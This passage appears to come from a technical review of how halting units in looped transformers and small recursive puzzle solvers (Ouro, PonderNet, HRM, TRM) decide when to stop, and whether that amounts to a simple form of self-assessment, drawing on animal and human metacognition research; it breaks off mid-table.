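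Skipping loops can do more harm in other architectures. *CHASE* describes the same kind of halting unit on a looped version of Mamba, a design that carries a running state through the text instead of looking up keys and values. Selecting which loop to read improved accuracy but saved no computation. When the team actually skipped the loops, prediction got much worse because the running state lacked the skipped tokens' updates. Continued training with those updates missing fixed most of the damage, and the model then ran roughly half of its loops.

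Mishra and colleagues also doubt that Ouro's stopping times reflect difficulty. At the thresholds they used, nearly all tokens stopped at the second or third loop and none at the first. Most tokens stopped at the same loop as the token before them. With a threshold of 0.3, the Thinking models stopped at the second loop for about 80% of the tokens they generated.

Mishra and colleagues argue that the entropy reward discourages sharply peaked stopping distributions because it applies to each token separately. Suppose a model has four possible loops, four tokens each have a different best loop, and the halting unit puts all of each token's probability on the right one. Each token's distribution is then as far as possible from uniform, with a divergence of ln 4, or about 1.39, even though the four tokens together use all the loops equally. Mishra and colleagues propose applying the penalty to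 the average distribution over a training batch, which would have zero divergence in this example. In 160-million-parameter models that they trained from scratch, this change made individual tokens' stopping distributions much more sharply peaked.

The entropy reward is probably only part of the explanation. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* describes the unit in the released models as the product of both training stages, and the second stage has no entropy reward. Ouro also improves mostly in the early loops. On MMLU, the smaller model gains 19 points from the second loop, 6 from the third and less than 1 from the fourth. Many tokens may stop at the second or third loop because their improvement ends there.

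### Predicted, realized and batched loops

Wu and colleagues tested how well halting signals describe the computation a model performs. They pretrained more than 100 models of 140 million to 1.3 billion parameters, most with a maximum of eight loops, and trained most configurations three times. They trained one group with the mixture loss, which scores a single prediction made from a weighted average of the states, and the other with PonderNet's per-step loss, which scores the prediction after every loop. For comparison, they trained other models without a halting unit, using a random number of loops.

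Each model has three reported loop counts. The predicted count is the mean of the halting distribution. The realized count is the average number of loops per token under the exit rule. The batched count is the number of loops the hardware runs when it generates 32 texts together, since a batch continues until its slowest token has stopped.

| Model | Exit threshold | Predicted | Realized | Batched |
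|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture loss, 370M | 90% | 3.74 | 7.76 | 8.0 |
| Per-step loss, 370M | 30% | 4.07 | 2.83 | 4.40 |
| Per-step loss, 770M | 30% | 4.00 | 2.75 | 4.37 |
| Ouro 2.6B (at most four loops) | 50% | 3.41 | 3.55 | 3.96 |

The mixture-trained models of other sizes behaved like the one in the table, with predictions of 3.6 to 3.8 loops and actual averages of 7.6 to 7.9. At 370 million parameters, at least 76% of tokens must have run all eight loops, since any token that stopped early ran at most seven.

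Part of the discrepancy arises because the exit rule stops at a percentile of the distribution, which can be far from its mean. Wu and colleagues' token with a predicted mean of 3.7 loops has 18% of its probability on the eighth. That loop contributes 8 × 0.18 = 1.44 to the mean, and the other seven contribute about 2.3. With a 90% threshold, the token runs all eight loops because more than 10% of its probability is on the last. A more extreme token, with 89% on the first loop and 11% on the eighth, would have a mean below 1.8 and would still run all eight.

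The prior alone does not explain these long runs. A unit that reproduced the prior exactly would reach 90% at the sixth loop, so the trained units put more weight on late loops than the prior did.

Lowering the threshold reduces the number of loops actually run, but the model's predictions get much worse. With a threshold of 50%, the mixture-trained 370-million-parameter model ran 3.02 loops per token, and its error rose from 1.081 to 1.276 bits per byte. The model without a halting unit reached 1.108 with the same number of loops. The mixture-trained model's early states were not usable by themselves, so a cautious exit rule does not explain why it kept running after about four loops. In a mixture-trained model, 33% on the first loop means that the first state supplies a third of the blend, and training never tests whether that state works as an answer by itself.

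A halting distribution can therefore be wrong about when the model stops and about when the model's state is good enough to stop. Both errors matter for the self-assessment view, because someone who read only these halting signals would think the models finished most tokens before the halfway point.

Scoring every loop removes the second error only if the prior is strong enough. With β = 0.01, per-step models still ran more than six of eight loops, even at a threshold of 5%. Wu and colleagues trace this to weighting the loss by the stopping probabilities, which also causes the upward drift under a weak prior. When they forced 140-million-parameter models to stop after one loop, raising β to 0.1 improved the per-step model by 0.39 bits per byte and made the mixture-trained model slightly worse. On a second set of training texts, both models improved at one loop, but only the per-step model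 improved much at two to four loops.

In the table, even the successful per-step models run about 1.2 loops fewer than their predicted average, because a 30% threshold is an early percentile. The threshold is chosen after training, and a different choice can make them run more loops than predicted.

The batched loop count carries even less information about a particular token, because the slowest token in the batch determines it. Batching also removes most of the practical benefit. At 370 million parameters, the per-step model was better than the model without a halting unit by 0.022 bits per byte at equal realized loops, but by only 0.001 at equal batched loops. When Wu and colleagues timed the per-step model on 32 texts at once, it ran 1.6 times as fast as it did with eight loops. A fixed run of the same average length would have been 2.3 times as fast as eight loops.

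### Which tokens get the extra loops

Differences between tokens can be informative even when the average is misleading. To test for this, Wu and colleagues shuffled the exit rule's loop counts among the tokens. Total computation stayed the same, so any loss of quality had to come from giving loops to the wrong tokens. In the 140-million-parameter per-step model, shuffling worsened performance by 0.008 bits per byte, about two-fifths of the model's advantage over the one without a halting unit. The unit's choices were better than chance, though the effect was small.

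They then sorted tokens into fifths by the prediction loss that remained after all eight loops. For the 370-million-parameter model, the results were:

| | Lowest loss | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loops run | 2.06 | 2.69 | 3.06 | 3.11 | 3.21 |
| Improvement from one loop to eight | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

The tokens with the highest remaining loss got the most loops, but the middle fifth by remaining loss benefited most from them. Across the three model sizes, the rank correlation of stopping time was 0.48 to 0.56 with remaining loss and 0.21 to 0.23 with improvement. This fits poorly with the view that halting is only a way to allocate computation, since an efficient allocation would follow the improvement. The halting units followed something closer to difficulty, meaning how badly the model predicts the token.

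Ouro's unit did much better at finding the tokens that benefit. Wu and colleagues set the 2.6-billion-parameter model's threshold to 5%, low enough that some tokens stopped at each of the four loops. They then measured what each group's loss would have been at every loop.

| Loop at which the token stopped | Share of tokens | Loss after loop 1 | Loop 2 | Loop 3 | Loop 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
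| 1 | 18.5% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 30.6% | 4.02 | 2.35 | 2.31 | 2.30 |
| 3 | 38.8% | 7.21 | 4.94 | 3.38 | 3.33 |
| 4 | 12.1% | 8.34 | 7.40 | 5.08 | 3.94 |

In each group that ran more than one loop, the last loop before stopping reduced the loss by 1.1 to 1.7. The next loop, where there was one, would have reduced it by less than 0.05. The unit's choices lowered the loss by 0.30 bits per byte compared with assigning two or three loops regardless of the token, at the same average number of loops. This gain was far larger than in Wu and colleagues' own models. Ouro can gain more from good choices because its quality depends much more steeply on the number of loops. Its second training stage also rewarded the unit for detecting improvement, which may have helped.

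This result also qualifies Mishra and colleagues' finding that no tokens stop at the first loop. They used thresholds of 0.3 and above on benchmark questions. At a threshold of 0.05, nearly a fifth of tokens stopped at the first loop, and those tokens would have gained almost nothing from more loops. The unit had separated the easy tokens from the rest, but this was not visible at the higher thresholds.

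The final column shows another pattern, which neither training stage was designed to produce. Tokens that stopped at the first loop would have had an average loss of 0.66 if they had run through all four, while those that ran to the fourth had an average loss of 3.94. Tokens that ran longer were therefore predicted less well, even after the extra computation. A high loss is not always a mistake, however, because some tokens, such as the name a novelist chose for a character who has just appeared, can't be reliably predicted with any number of loops.

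## Halting units trained to predict whether the answer is right

Ouro's halting unit is trained to predict whether the latest loop helped. In two small puzzle-solving networks from 2025, the halting unit is instead trained to predict whether the current answer is right. This makes these units the strongest candidates for halting units that assess their networks' answers.

Both networks read a puzzle as a grid of symbols and output a completed grid. Sudoku-Extreme contains very hard Sudokus, with only 1,000 for training. In Maze-Hard, the task is to find the shortest path through a 30 × 30 maze. Each ARC-AGI puzzle gives a few examples of a rule that transforms coloured grids, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid.

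### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model: two values

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a network (HRM) with 27 million parameters and two recurrent parts, one of which updates several times for each update of the other. Each full round of updates, called a loop here (the papers call it a segment or a supervision step), produces a complete answer. During training, the weights change after every loop and the state carries over to the next, for up to 16 loops.

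After each loop, the halting unit reads the state of the slower part and outputs two numbers between 0 and 1. Q_halt is the value of stopping now and Q_cont is the value of continuing. Wang and colleagues train them by Q-learning, a method that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. Stopping earns 1 if the whole grid is right and 0 otherwise, while continuing earns nothing in itself. The targets after loop *t* are therefore:

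- for Q_halt(t): 1 if the answer exactly matches the solution, otherwise 0;
- for Q_cont(t): the larger of Q_halt(t+1) and Q_cont(t+1), or just Q_halt(t+1) once the run has reached the maximum number of loops.

The network stops when Q_halt exceeds Q_cont. In some training runs, a randomly chosen minimum number of loops forces it to continue for longer.

Unlike ACT, this scheme does not penalize extra loops. If the unit's estimated chance of being right is 60% for the current answer and 80% after more loops, the network continues, however many loops that takes. If the estimates were perfectly accurate, stopping would be strictly better only if further loops might turn a right answer into a wrong one.

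The targets still slightly favour stopping when the current answer is right. The target for Q_halt is then exactly 1, while the target for Q_cont is the output of a sigmoid and so slightly less than 1. When the answer is wrong, the target for Q_halt is exactly 0 and the target for Q_cont is slightly more than 0, which favours continuing.

### The Tiny Recursive Model: one probability

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, simplified HRM into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a single two-layer network with 5 to 7 million parameters on most tasks. It solved 87.4% of the Sudoku-Extreme test puzzles, compared with HRM's 55.0%. HRM needs an extra pass through the network at each training step to compute the target for Q_cont. TRM drops Q_cont and keeps one halting signal, λ, with the loss

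−c × ln λ − (1 − c) × ln(1 − λ),

where c is 1 if the whole answer is right and 0 otherwise. Training on a puzzle stops once λ exceeds 0.5.

This loss rewards calibrated probabilities. Suppose that 70% of the answers are right among states the unit can't distinguish. The average loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the unit outputs 0.7, and rises to 0.93 if it outputs 0.95. ACT and PonderNet have no such term, so a poorly calibrated signal falls short of the training objective in TRM but not in them. Even in TRM, good calibration on the training puzzles doesn't guarantee good calibration on new ones.

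Dropping Q_cont also changes the decision. With a 60% chance of being right now and 80% later, HRM would continue and TRM would stop.

### Correctness and improvement as targets

In an invented example, the network solves Sudoku A at the third loop but gets stuck on Sudoku B and never solves it. The improvement target in the table is 1 (stop) if the latest loop fixed no cells and 0 (continue) if it fixed some. Ouro's training on loss improvement uses a graded version of this target.

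| | Loop 1 | Loop 2 | Loop 3 | Loop 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle A: wrong cells | 20 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Correctness target | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Improvement target | none | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Puzzle B: wrong cells | 20 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Correctness target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Improvement target | none | 0 | 1 | 1 |

By the fourth loop, a unit trained on improvement should give a high signal for both puzzles, because more loops would not improve either answer. A unit trained on correctness should stay low on puzzle B at every loop, so an observer can tell that the answer is wrong. However, the network then runs for the maximum number of loops on a puzzle it will never solve. The correctness target is therefore better for judging answers but worse for saving computation.

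Halting units for puzzles can also be trained to predict improvement. In *Think Before You Paint* (2026), the unit ends a run when it predicts that another step would bring no improvement. On Sudokus made of handwritten digits, halting this way cut the reasoning network's training time from 72 hours to 26.

A low correctness signal is also ambiguous, because the network may still solve the puzzle later. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (Krishna, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran TRMs for 512 loops instead of 16 on 1,000 hard Sudokus. One version had failed on 408 of them after 16 loops but solved 283 of those by loop 512. A perfectly accurate unit would have given all 408 a low signal at loop 16. TRM has no equivalent of HRM's Q_cont, which could in principle separate the puzzles the network will solve from those it won't, at least within the loop limit. Q_cont's target is close to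 1 for a puzzle the network is about to solve and close to 0 for one it never solves.

### What changes when researchers remove halting

Both networks use halting mainly to speed up training. When the network halts on one puzzle, another takes its place in the batch, so the network sees a greater variety of puzzles for the same amount of computation. According to Jolicoeur-Martineau, HRM averaged fewer than two loops per Sudoku-Extreme puzzle in training. At test time, both networks ignore the halting signal and run all 16 loops. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) keeps this arrangement.

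*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports detailed ablations, which are experiments that remove or change one part of a system at a time. Training with learned halting beat training with a fixed 16 loops by only a few percentage points. Adding loops mattered far more. Going from one loop to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. Much of this benefit came from training. A model trained with up to 16 loops but allowed only one at test time still beat a model trained with one loop by more than 15 points. When comparing learned halting with fixed loops, ARC Prize ran the maximum number of loops at test time, and it left the effect of halting at test time as an open question.

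Jolicoeur-Martineau also tested how halting affects training. TRM scored 86.1% on Sudoku-Extreme with the Q_cont loss and 87.4% without it, a difference Jolicoeur-Martineau did not consider significant. Removing halting altogether significantly reduced performance on new puzzles, probably because the network spent too long on the same examples.

Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, turned on HRM's halting at test time and tried a range of thresholds on Sudoku. Accuracy was highest when the model ran every loop. This is compatible with the earlier report by Wang and colleagues that halting gave similar accuracy with far fewer loops.

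Ge and colleagues' result is also only weak evidence against the halting signal. Krishna and colleagues found that one TRM never lost the solution once it had reached it on 859 of the 875 puzzles it solved, and that it lost but then recovered the solution on the other 16. If right answers almost always survive further loops, even a perfect halting signal could only match the accuracy of a full run.

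A fairer test is whether the signal identifies the puzzles that need more work. *A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope* (2026) describes compressed looped models that spend extra steps on puzzles where the halting unit has not yet signalled them to stop. Giving the same extra steps to randomly chosen puzzles reduced the benefit by about two percentage points, so the signal was informative, though the gain was modest.

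### Predicting correctness on held-out puzzles

The best measurements of how well the signal predicts correctness come from *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2026). They recorded TRM's halting signal, λ, on 100 held-out logic puzzles from Pencil Puzzle Bench. By the end of the runs, λ averaged about 0.998 for puzzles the network got right and 0.002 for those it got wrong.

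A unit that had only learned to recognize easy puzzles would also score well in this comparison. In a second experiment that avoids this problem, Sghaier and colleagues added random noise to the network's state, ran it many times on the same puzzle, and chose the answer with the highest halting signal. Since the puzzle is the same in every run, the signal can only help if it responds to something that differs between runs. The N-Queens results below come from 20 runs per puzzle and the others from 100.

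| Puzzles | One run without noise | Highest halting signal | Most common answer | At least one run right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pencil puzzles | 81.2% | 94.6% | 86.2% | 96.0% |
| N-Queens, 16 × 16 | 48.1% | 75.5% | 43.1% | 82.1% |
| Maze-Hard, any shortest path | 90.8% | 91.3% | 93.2% | 98.0% |

In N-Queens, the network must complete a board so that no queen attacks another. The last column shows the best result that any method of choosing between the runs could achieve. On the pencil puzzles, choosing by the halting signal achieved about nine-tenths of the possible gain over a single run, and on N-Queens about four-fifths. On mazes it achieved almost none of the gain, and taking the most common answer worked better.

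Sghaier and colleagues suspect that the method helps less when answers are hard to verify. That would fit the results for mazes, since confirming that a path is the shortest means ruling out all the alternatives, while checking for attacking queens requires only the finished board. Faulty labels may also contribute. Maze-Hard stores one shortest path per maze even when there are several, so training probably taught the unit to mark some correct paths as wrong.

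The signal also becomes unreliable in unfamiliar states. On Sudoku-Extreme, choosing the answer with the halting signal gave 98.5% accuracy at low noise but only 80.0% at the highest noise level. Choosing the most common answer instead stayed within four points of its own 98.5% peak, so right answers were still plentiful and the signal was scoring some wrong ones higher.

Selection shows discrimination, or how well the signal ranks answers. Sghaier and colleagues do not report a calibration error, so it is unknown whether answers with a signal of 0.7 are right 70% of the time.

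*Speed is Confidence* (Dillon, 2026) used the halting signal to choose among twelve TRM runs working in parallel on the same Sudoku. The first run to signal a stop supplied the answer. On 38,400 test puzzles, this gave 97.2% accuracy, compared with 91.5% for averaging the runs' predictions.

The evidence for HRM is much weaker. In a blog post, *The Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Sawtell-Rickson (2025) found a correlation of 0.8 between the model's halting probability and its success on ARC puzzles. But the model was overconfident, and some predictions with more than 95% confidence were completely wrong. It had also probably memorized many of the puzzles. HRM does not see a puzzle's examples when it answers, and instead receives an identifier that it learned to associate with the rule. Sawtell-Rickson had blanked the identifiers, yet the model still scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, even though an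 input grid alone doesn't reveal the rule.

None of these results shows what the unit detects, though it might be broken rules. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) trained simple classifiers on HRM's internal states. The classifiers identified which Sudoku cells were right and where the grid broke the rules with about 90% accuracy. The states therefore contain this information, but removing it did no more damage than removing random directions, so the network may not use it.

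The unit might instead detect whether the network's state has settled. In Krishna and colleagues' experiments, the state changed much less from loop to loop once the network had found the solution, but it kept changing on puzzles the network never solved. A unit that only recognized settled states would therefore predict correctness very well on Sudoku without checking the answer. It would fail on a task where the network often settled on wrong answers.

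The halting unit detects something in the state, not in the finished grid. When Sghaier and colleagues sampled several different grids from one state, all of them received the same halting signal.

### Narrow tasks, missing labels and no words

These networks are highly specialized. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) took HRM, trained on very hard Sudokus, and tested it on trivial ones with a single row or cell missing. It held on to the right answer only about 75% of the time, and sometimes it never filled in the correct digit even when only one was missing. On ARC, the network trains on each test puzzle's examples and needs the puzzle's identifier, so the test puzzles are "held-out" only in a restricted sense. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that TRM's accuracy fell to zero with a blank or random identifier. A halting unit's good predictions on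 familiar kinds of puzzle are therefore little reason to trust it elsewhere.

Training on correctness also requires known correct answers. A Sudoku has one solution, so an exact comparison shows whether an output is right, but much ordinary text has no single right continuation. When training a language model, it is always possible to measure whether another loop made the actual next token more probable, so improvement is the easier target to use at scale. After training, the unit has no correct answers to check against, so nothing corrects its predictions if new problems differ from the training problems.

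HRM and TRM can't produce statements about their halting signals either, because they output only grids of digits, colours or maze cells. The halting mechanism can also work in a language model. *CosmicFish-HRM* (2026) describes a compact language model that computes halt and continue scores after each reasoning step. At test time, the model adds 0.35 to the halt score to encourage early stops, so it can stop even when the halt score was lower than the continue score before this addition.

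## The case that halting is a simple form of self-assessment

Whether halting units assess their own networks depends on how much "self-assessment" requires. Psychologists and philosophers have had much the same argument about monkeys, rats and infants, which regulate their own thinking but can't describe it. Their theories and experiments concern people and animals, so applying them to a halting unit is an extrapolation, and it works better for some designs than for others.

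### Metacognition without concepts of mind

The philosopher Joëlle Proust offers the theory that best supports this view. In *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, Proust (2019) defines metacognition as a set of abilities for monitoring and controlling one's own cognitive activity. This is broader than the definition used by some theorists, who reserve the term for thoughts about one's own mental states, such as "I'm not sure I remember this", which requires a concept of remembering. In what Proust calls procedural metacognition, a person or animal monitors and controls its cognitive activity without representing any mental state as a mental state. For example, a feeling that a name is on the tip of the tongue can keep someone searching for it, whether or not they have any beliefs about how memory works.

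According to Proust, the cues behind these feelings come from the processing, not the subject matter. They include how long an answer takes to arrive and how many alternatives a question brings to mind. The brain learns from past successes and failures which cues to rely on. An earlier statement of the view, *Does metacognition necessarily involve metarepresentation?*, describes a task-specific system that "monitors its own internal feedback by using quantitative cues". That description would also fit a halting unit.

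*Metacognition* (Proust, 2025) traces the concept back to the test-operate-test-exit loop, which George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram described in 1960. A system running this loop compares its current state with a goal, acts on any discrepancy, tests again, and exits when no discrepancy remains. A network that computes a halting signal after every loop has the same structure.

But a thermostat has much the same structure, so the structure can't be enough. Proust's theory also requires the cues to have been associated with success or failure in the past. TRM is the best case for the self-assessment view, because training on correctness gives its unit the same kind of feedback that makes a feeling of knowing reliable. Ouro's unit is a weaker case because it is trained on improvement, and ACT's is a poor one because it gets no separate feedback on either correctness or improvement.

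Proust's theory also requires conscious feelings, which no halting unit is known to have. Critics object that if unconscious prediction and control were enough, keeping one's balance would count as metacognition. Proust replies that metacognition, unlike balancing, evaluates activities that aim at information, such as remembering or solving a problem. Proust also replies that metacognitive feelings are conscious, so the agent can act on them or set them aside.

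The first reply does not exclude halting units, because solving a Sudoku aims at information, but the second probably does. Proust denies that the brain is metacognitive when it combines the senses, weighting each by its reliability, because that process is automatic and unconscious. A halting unit with a fixed threshold is just as automatic, and there is no evidence that it has feelings. Defenders of the self-assessment view can therefore make only the weaker claim that the unit does the evaluating part of procedural metacognition, without the feelings or the freedom to overrule them.

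### Animals that decline hard trials

Much of the evidence for procedural metacognition comes from experiments that let animals skip a question. J. David Smith and colleagues ran many of them with macaques. Carruthers and Williams (2019) describe the usual design in *Comparative Metacognition*. The monkey makes a perceptual judgement, such as comparing the lengths of two lines. A right answer earns a reward and a wrong one brings a short time-out. Instead of answering, the monkey can choose a third symbol to skip to the next trial. Most macaques choose it more often as the judgement gets harder. People respond very similarly and say that they skipped because they were unsure.

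A monkey might also learn to do this without monitoring anything, simply because certain stimuli have often led to time-outs. The psychologist Robert Hampton therefore proposed a set of rules, which Proust lists. Skipping has to improve the animal's results on the main task, and three simpler explanations have to fail. Each of the three has a counterpart in a network:

- The animal's choice might reflect only how strongly the visible options compete. A halting unit might likewise respond only to how strongly the output favours one answer.
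- A cue in the environment might trigger the choice. The counterpart is a feature of the input, such as its length.
- The animal might be using its own outward behaviour, such as hesitation. A halting unit might simply count loops.

A rat experiment by Adam Kepecs and Zachary Mainen is particularly good evidence against the second explanation. As Proust describes it, rats smelled a mixture of odours, indicated which one was dominant, and then waited several seconds for a possible reward. They could give up and start a new trial, so the time they were willing to wait measured their confidence. The rats chose correctly on some trials and wrongly on others with the same mixture, and their confidence differed between the two, which a learned association with the smell could not explain. About 20% of the neurons recorded in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, predicted whether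 the choice was right.

TRM has passed a similar test. When Sghaier and colleagues added noise and ran TRM repeatedly on the same pencil puzzle, its halting signal picked out the better answers, though it helped little on mazes. This is the best evidence for the self-assessment view, and because it comes from a neural network, it doesn't depend on an analogy with animals.

However, the rats acted on their confidence, while TRM does not use its halting signal at test time and runs every loop. A researcher had to add a rule to make use of the signal. The best evidence of monitoring therefore comes from a network that does not normally use its monitoring for control, rather than from the networks that do stop themselves.

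### Carruthers's objection

The philosopher Peter Carruthers accepts that monkeys make flexible decisions but denies that opt-out experiments show them monitoring their own minds. Carruthers and Williams argue that a metacognitive process has to be *about* another mental process, and that controlling the other process is not enough. Attention controls perception, yet nobody considers attention a form of metacognition. Monitoring isn't enough either. The brain constantly checks unattended sights and sounds for anything important, but it evaluates the things seen and heard, not its own seeing and hearing.

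They explain the opt-out results as judgements of risk. When a comparison is hard, the monkey expects that either answer will probably lead to a time-out, so it prefers to skip. Its uncertainty affects its choice, but it doesn't need to represent that uncertainty. Results from capuchin monkeys fit this explanation. Capuchins didn't use the skip symbol well when there were two possible answers and a guess would succeed half the time. They began to use it well when there were six possible answers and a guess would succeed less than 20% of the time. The higher risk is a more plausible reason for this change than a sudden ability to monitor their own minds.

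Carruthers and Williams also cite an experiment they ran with Nicholson and other colleagues. Adults did an opt-out task like the monkeys' and rated their confidence in a separate task that used the same kind of material. If the two tasks drew on the same ability, people who did well on one should have tended to do well on the other, but the correlation was close to zero. Autistic participants did as well as the others on the opt-out task but worse on the confidence ratings.

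This result is weaker evidence against Proust's theory than it seems, because the theory already says that skipping and explicit judgements rely on two separate capacities. Carruthers and Williams concede that this could be so, although they see little reason to think it is. Proust cites as support a study that found a similar split in children. Three-and-a-half-year-olds looked longer at the confident faces on a rating scale when they had remembered correctly, but the confidence they reported was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Both sides can therefore accept the data, but they disagree about whether an evaluation that never becomes an explicit judgement should count as metacognition.

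Carruthers's objection, applied to a halting unit, would be that the signal is about the puzzle rather than the network. TRM's state represents a Sudoku grid. If a high signal means only that this grid breaks no rules, the unit is doing what a person does when checking a stranger's finished Sudoku. Proust's processing cues, such as whether the state has stopped changing, would be about the network. A unit that checked the rules would judge answers better than one that only detected settling, but it would have a weaker claim to be assessing its own network. The experiments on TRM do not show which kind of unit it has, because on Sudoku the state usually settles when the answer is right.

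Carruthers has since accepted a narrow kind of metacognition without concepts, in decisions about how much mental effort to use. Carruthers argues that these decisions depend on a signal that represents how heavily the mind's resources are engaged. Halting is also a decision about effort, but the usual methods train the halting unit on the results of the computation, so nothing in training favors representing how much computation is under way.

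### Time and effort as cues to confidence

The time people take to make a decision affects how confident they feel about it. Kiani, Corthell and Shadlen (2014), in *Choice Certainty Is Informed by Both Evidence and Decision Time*, showed six people a cloud of moving dots and asked whether it was drifting up or down. The share of dots moving together varied from none to about half. Participants watched for as long as they liked, then answered by looking at one of two bars. They showed how certain they were by how far along the bar they looked.

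People were more certain when the motion was stronger. With equally strong motion, they were less certain when they had taken longer to answer, whether their answer was right or wrong. This was also true when the display repeated the same sequence of dots.

Slow decisions and low confidence could still share a cause, such as the brain registering the motion poorly on some trials. Kiani and colleagues therefore lengthened some decisions. On half of the trials with the weakest motion, they replayed preceding frames in reverse for 160 milliseconds, which should roughly cancel the evidence those frames had provided. Across five participants, decisions took about 223 milliseconds longer. Accuracy did not detectably change, although the test could have missed a difference smaller than 4.5 percentage points. Participants were nevertheless less certain, so the extra time itself seems to have lowered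 their confidence. Kiani and colleagues suggest that the brain uses elapsed time as a proxy for difficulty.

They explain the results with a model in which evidence for each answer builds up separately, and the first total to reach a threshold determines the choice. The winning total is always at the threshold when the decision ends, so it is the same for confident and doubtful decisions. The useful information is in the losing total and the elapsed time. Exit rules with a cumulative threshold have much the same property, so any information about confidence has to come mainly from the stopping time, the individual signals or the rest of the state.

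More effort sometimes goes with more confidence. *Knowing by Doing* (Koriat, 2015) describes an experiment in which people studied pairs of words worth either one point or three. They spent longer on the three-point pairs and were more confident of remembering them. But among pairs worth the same number of points, they were less confident about those they had studied for longer. Confidence in solutions to problems followed the same pattern. Koriat's explanation is that people who choose to work harder because more is at stake expect to do better, while people who have to work harder because an item is difficult take the effort as a sign that they will do worse.

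Running a third loop for every token raises Ouro's benchmark scores, but at a fixed exit threshold, the tokens that run longest are the ones it predicts worst. Pooling stopping times from several thresholds could easily hide or reverse this link between longer runs and worse predictions.

One part of the human findings does not carry over to the usual halting designs. Koriat argues that monitoring can follow control, as when people study an item, notice how much effort it took, and only then judge how well they know it, a judgement that can influence what they do next. In the usual halting designs, the network does not receive its stopping time as an input afterwards. It may take longer on inputs it gets wrong, but only an outside observer infers that a slow answer is doubtful.

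Confidence can also come before the decision to stop. *Metacognitive resources for adaptive learning* (Cortese, 2021) reviews evidence that confidence controls how long people keep gathering information, since someone who is already sure has no reason to continue. TRM's training follows the same order, stopping work on a puzzle once the estimated chance of being right exceeds 50%. This order matches halting units more closely than Koriat's does.

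### RTNet and MIND

RTNet, an image classifier by Farshad Rafiei and Dobromir Rahnev, applies the accumulation model to a neural network. It processes an image repeatedly, each time with weights drawn at random from a learned distribution, so the evidence varies from pass to pass. It adds up the evidence for each possible answer and stops when one total reaches a threshold. Like people, it is slower, less accurate and less confident on harder images. Its response times and confidence for individual images also correlated with those of 60 people who identified the same handwritten digits.

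RTNet makes it more plausible that a network's stopping time could carry information about confidence. But RTNet has no trained halting unit. The researchers set the threshold, and the running totals are an untrained readout. Accumulating noisy evidence can therefore produce a human-like link between slow answers and low confidence, without a separate part that has learned to assess anything. Finding such a link in a looped language model would not show that its halting unit assesses answers.

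Some researchers use the language of self-assessment to describe networks. In *MIND over Body*, Mathur, Pearlmutter and Plis (2025) present a network with "self-introspection capabilities". It adjusts how many parameters it uses based on its internal representation of the task, and adapts its computation time to the task's complexity. They report that a three-layer version classified images more accurately than much larger networks.

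"Introspection" is accurate here in the limited sense that the network's internal state affects how it processes the input, which is true of every halting unit since ACT. High accuracy shows at most that the network allocates its computation well. It would be evidence of introspection in a stronger sense if the network allocated computation differently on runs that end in right and wrong answers to the same input, or if its allocation predicted its errors. Accuracy scores can't establish either. *Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute* (2026) sets a higher standard by using the word for a language model's ability to predict both its own success and the computation it will need. By that standard, TRM's unit is a better candidate than MIND, even though Jolicoeur-Martineau described it only as a way to stop early.

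### What the view predicts

If halting is a simple form of self-assessment, the four claims should fare differently.

1. *Stopping time varies with difficulty.* It should, and the relevant kind of difficulty is the network's own error rate. Two inputs that need the same number of steps should get different numbers of loops if the network is more likely to fail on one of them. This should hold within a single exit threshold and penalty, for the reason that Koriat's experiments illustrate.
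2. *The halting signal predicts correctness.* The view depends most on this claim. The signal should be higher for right answers than for wrong ones even when the input is the same, as it was for TRM on pencil puzzles. The effect should be strongest in units trained on correctness and weaker in units trained on improvement. If a unit's signal did not separate right answers from wrong ones at all, it would be hard to say what the unit was assessing.
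3. *The signal carries more than the output's own probabilities.* This should hold if the unit uses processing cues, such as how quickly the state settled, because two runs can reach the same output probabilities by different routes. If it fails, the unit might still be assessing the answer, but an observer could learn as much from the output.
4. *The model can report the signal.* Nothing in Proust's account requires this. Infants and rats pass tests of procedural metacognition without saying anything, so a model that can't describe its halting signal would not count against the view. For Carruthers, a report would matter only if it came from a representation of the model's own processing.

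## The case that halting is only a decision about spending computation

Gradient descent trains a halting unit to do whatever lowers the training loss. TRM's loss is lower when its unit distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, so TRM is the best case for the self-assessment view. The losses in PonderNet and ACT have no such term. They train the unit to stop when further steps would not reduce the error enough to be worth taking, however large the error is. This follows from the derivatives of the two losses.

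### What PonderNet's loss rewards

PonderNet's prediction loss is the average of the losses at each step, weighted by the probability of stopping there. How it changes with a single halting signal, λₜ, depends on three quantities:

- rₜ, the probability that the network reaches step *t*;
- ℓₜ, the loss if it stops at step *t*;
- Cₜ, the expected loss if it continues past step *t*, given its later halting signals.

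The signal λₜ has no effect on runs that end before step *t*. A run that reaches step *t* stops there with probability λₜ and otherwise continues, so the part of the loss that depends on λₜ is

rₜ × [λₜ × ℓₜ + (1 − λₜ) × Cₜ].

Its derivative with respect to λₜ is

rₜ × (ℓₜ − Cₜ).

If continuing would give a lower loss than stopping, the derivative is positive and gradient descent lowers the halting signal; otherwise, if stopping would give the lower loss, it raises the signal. Only the differences between the losses matter, as in Ouro's first training stage.

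Here are three invented inputs, each with at most two steps. The second step takes the remaining probability, so λ₁ is the only signal to train.

| Input | Loss after step 1 | Loss after step 2 | Derivative for λ₁ |
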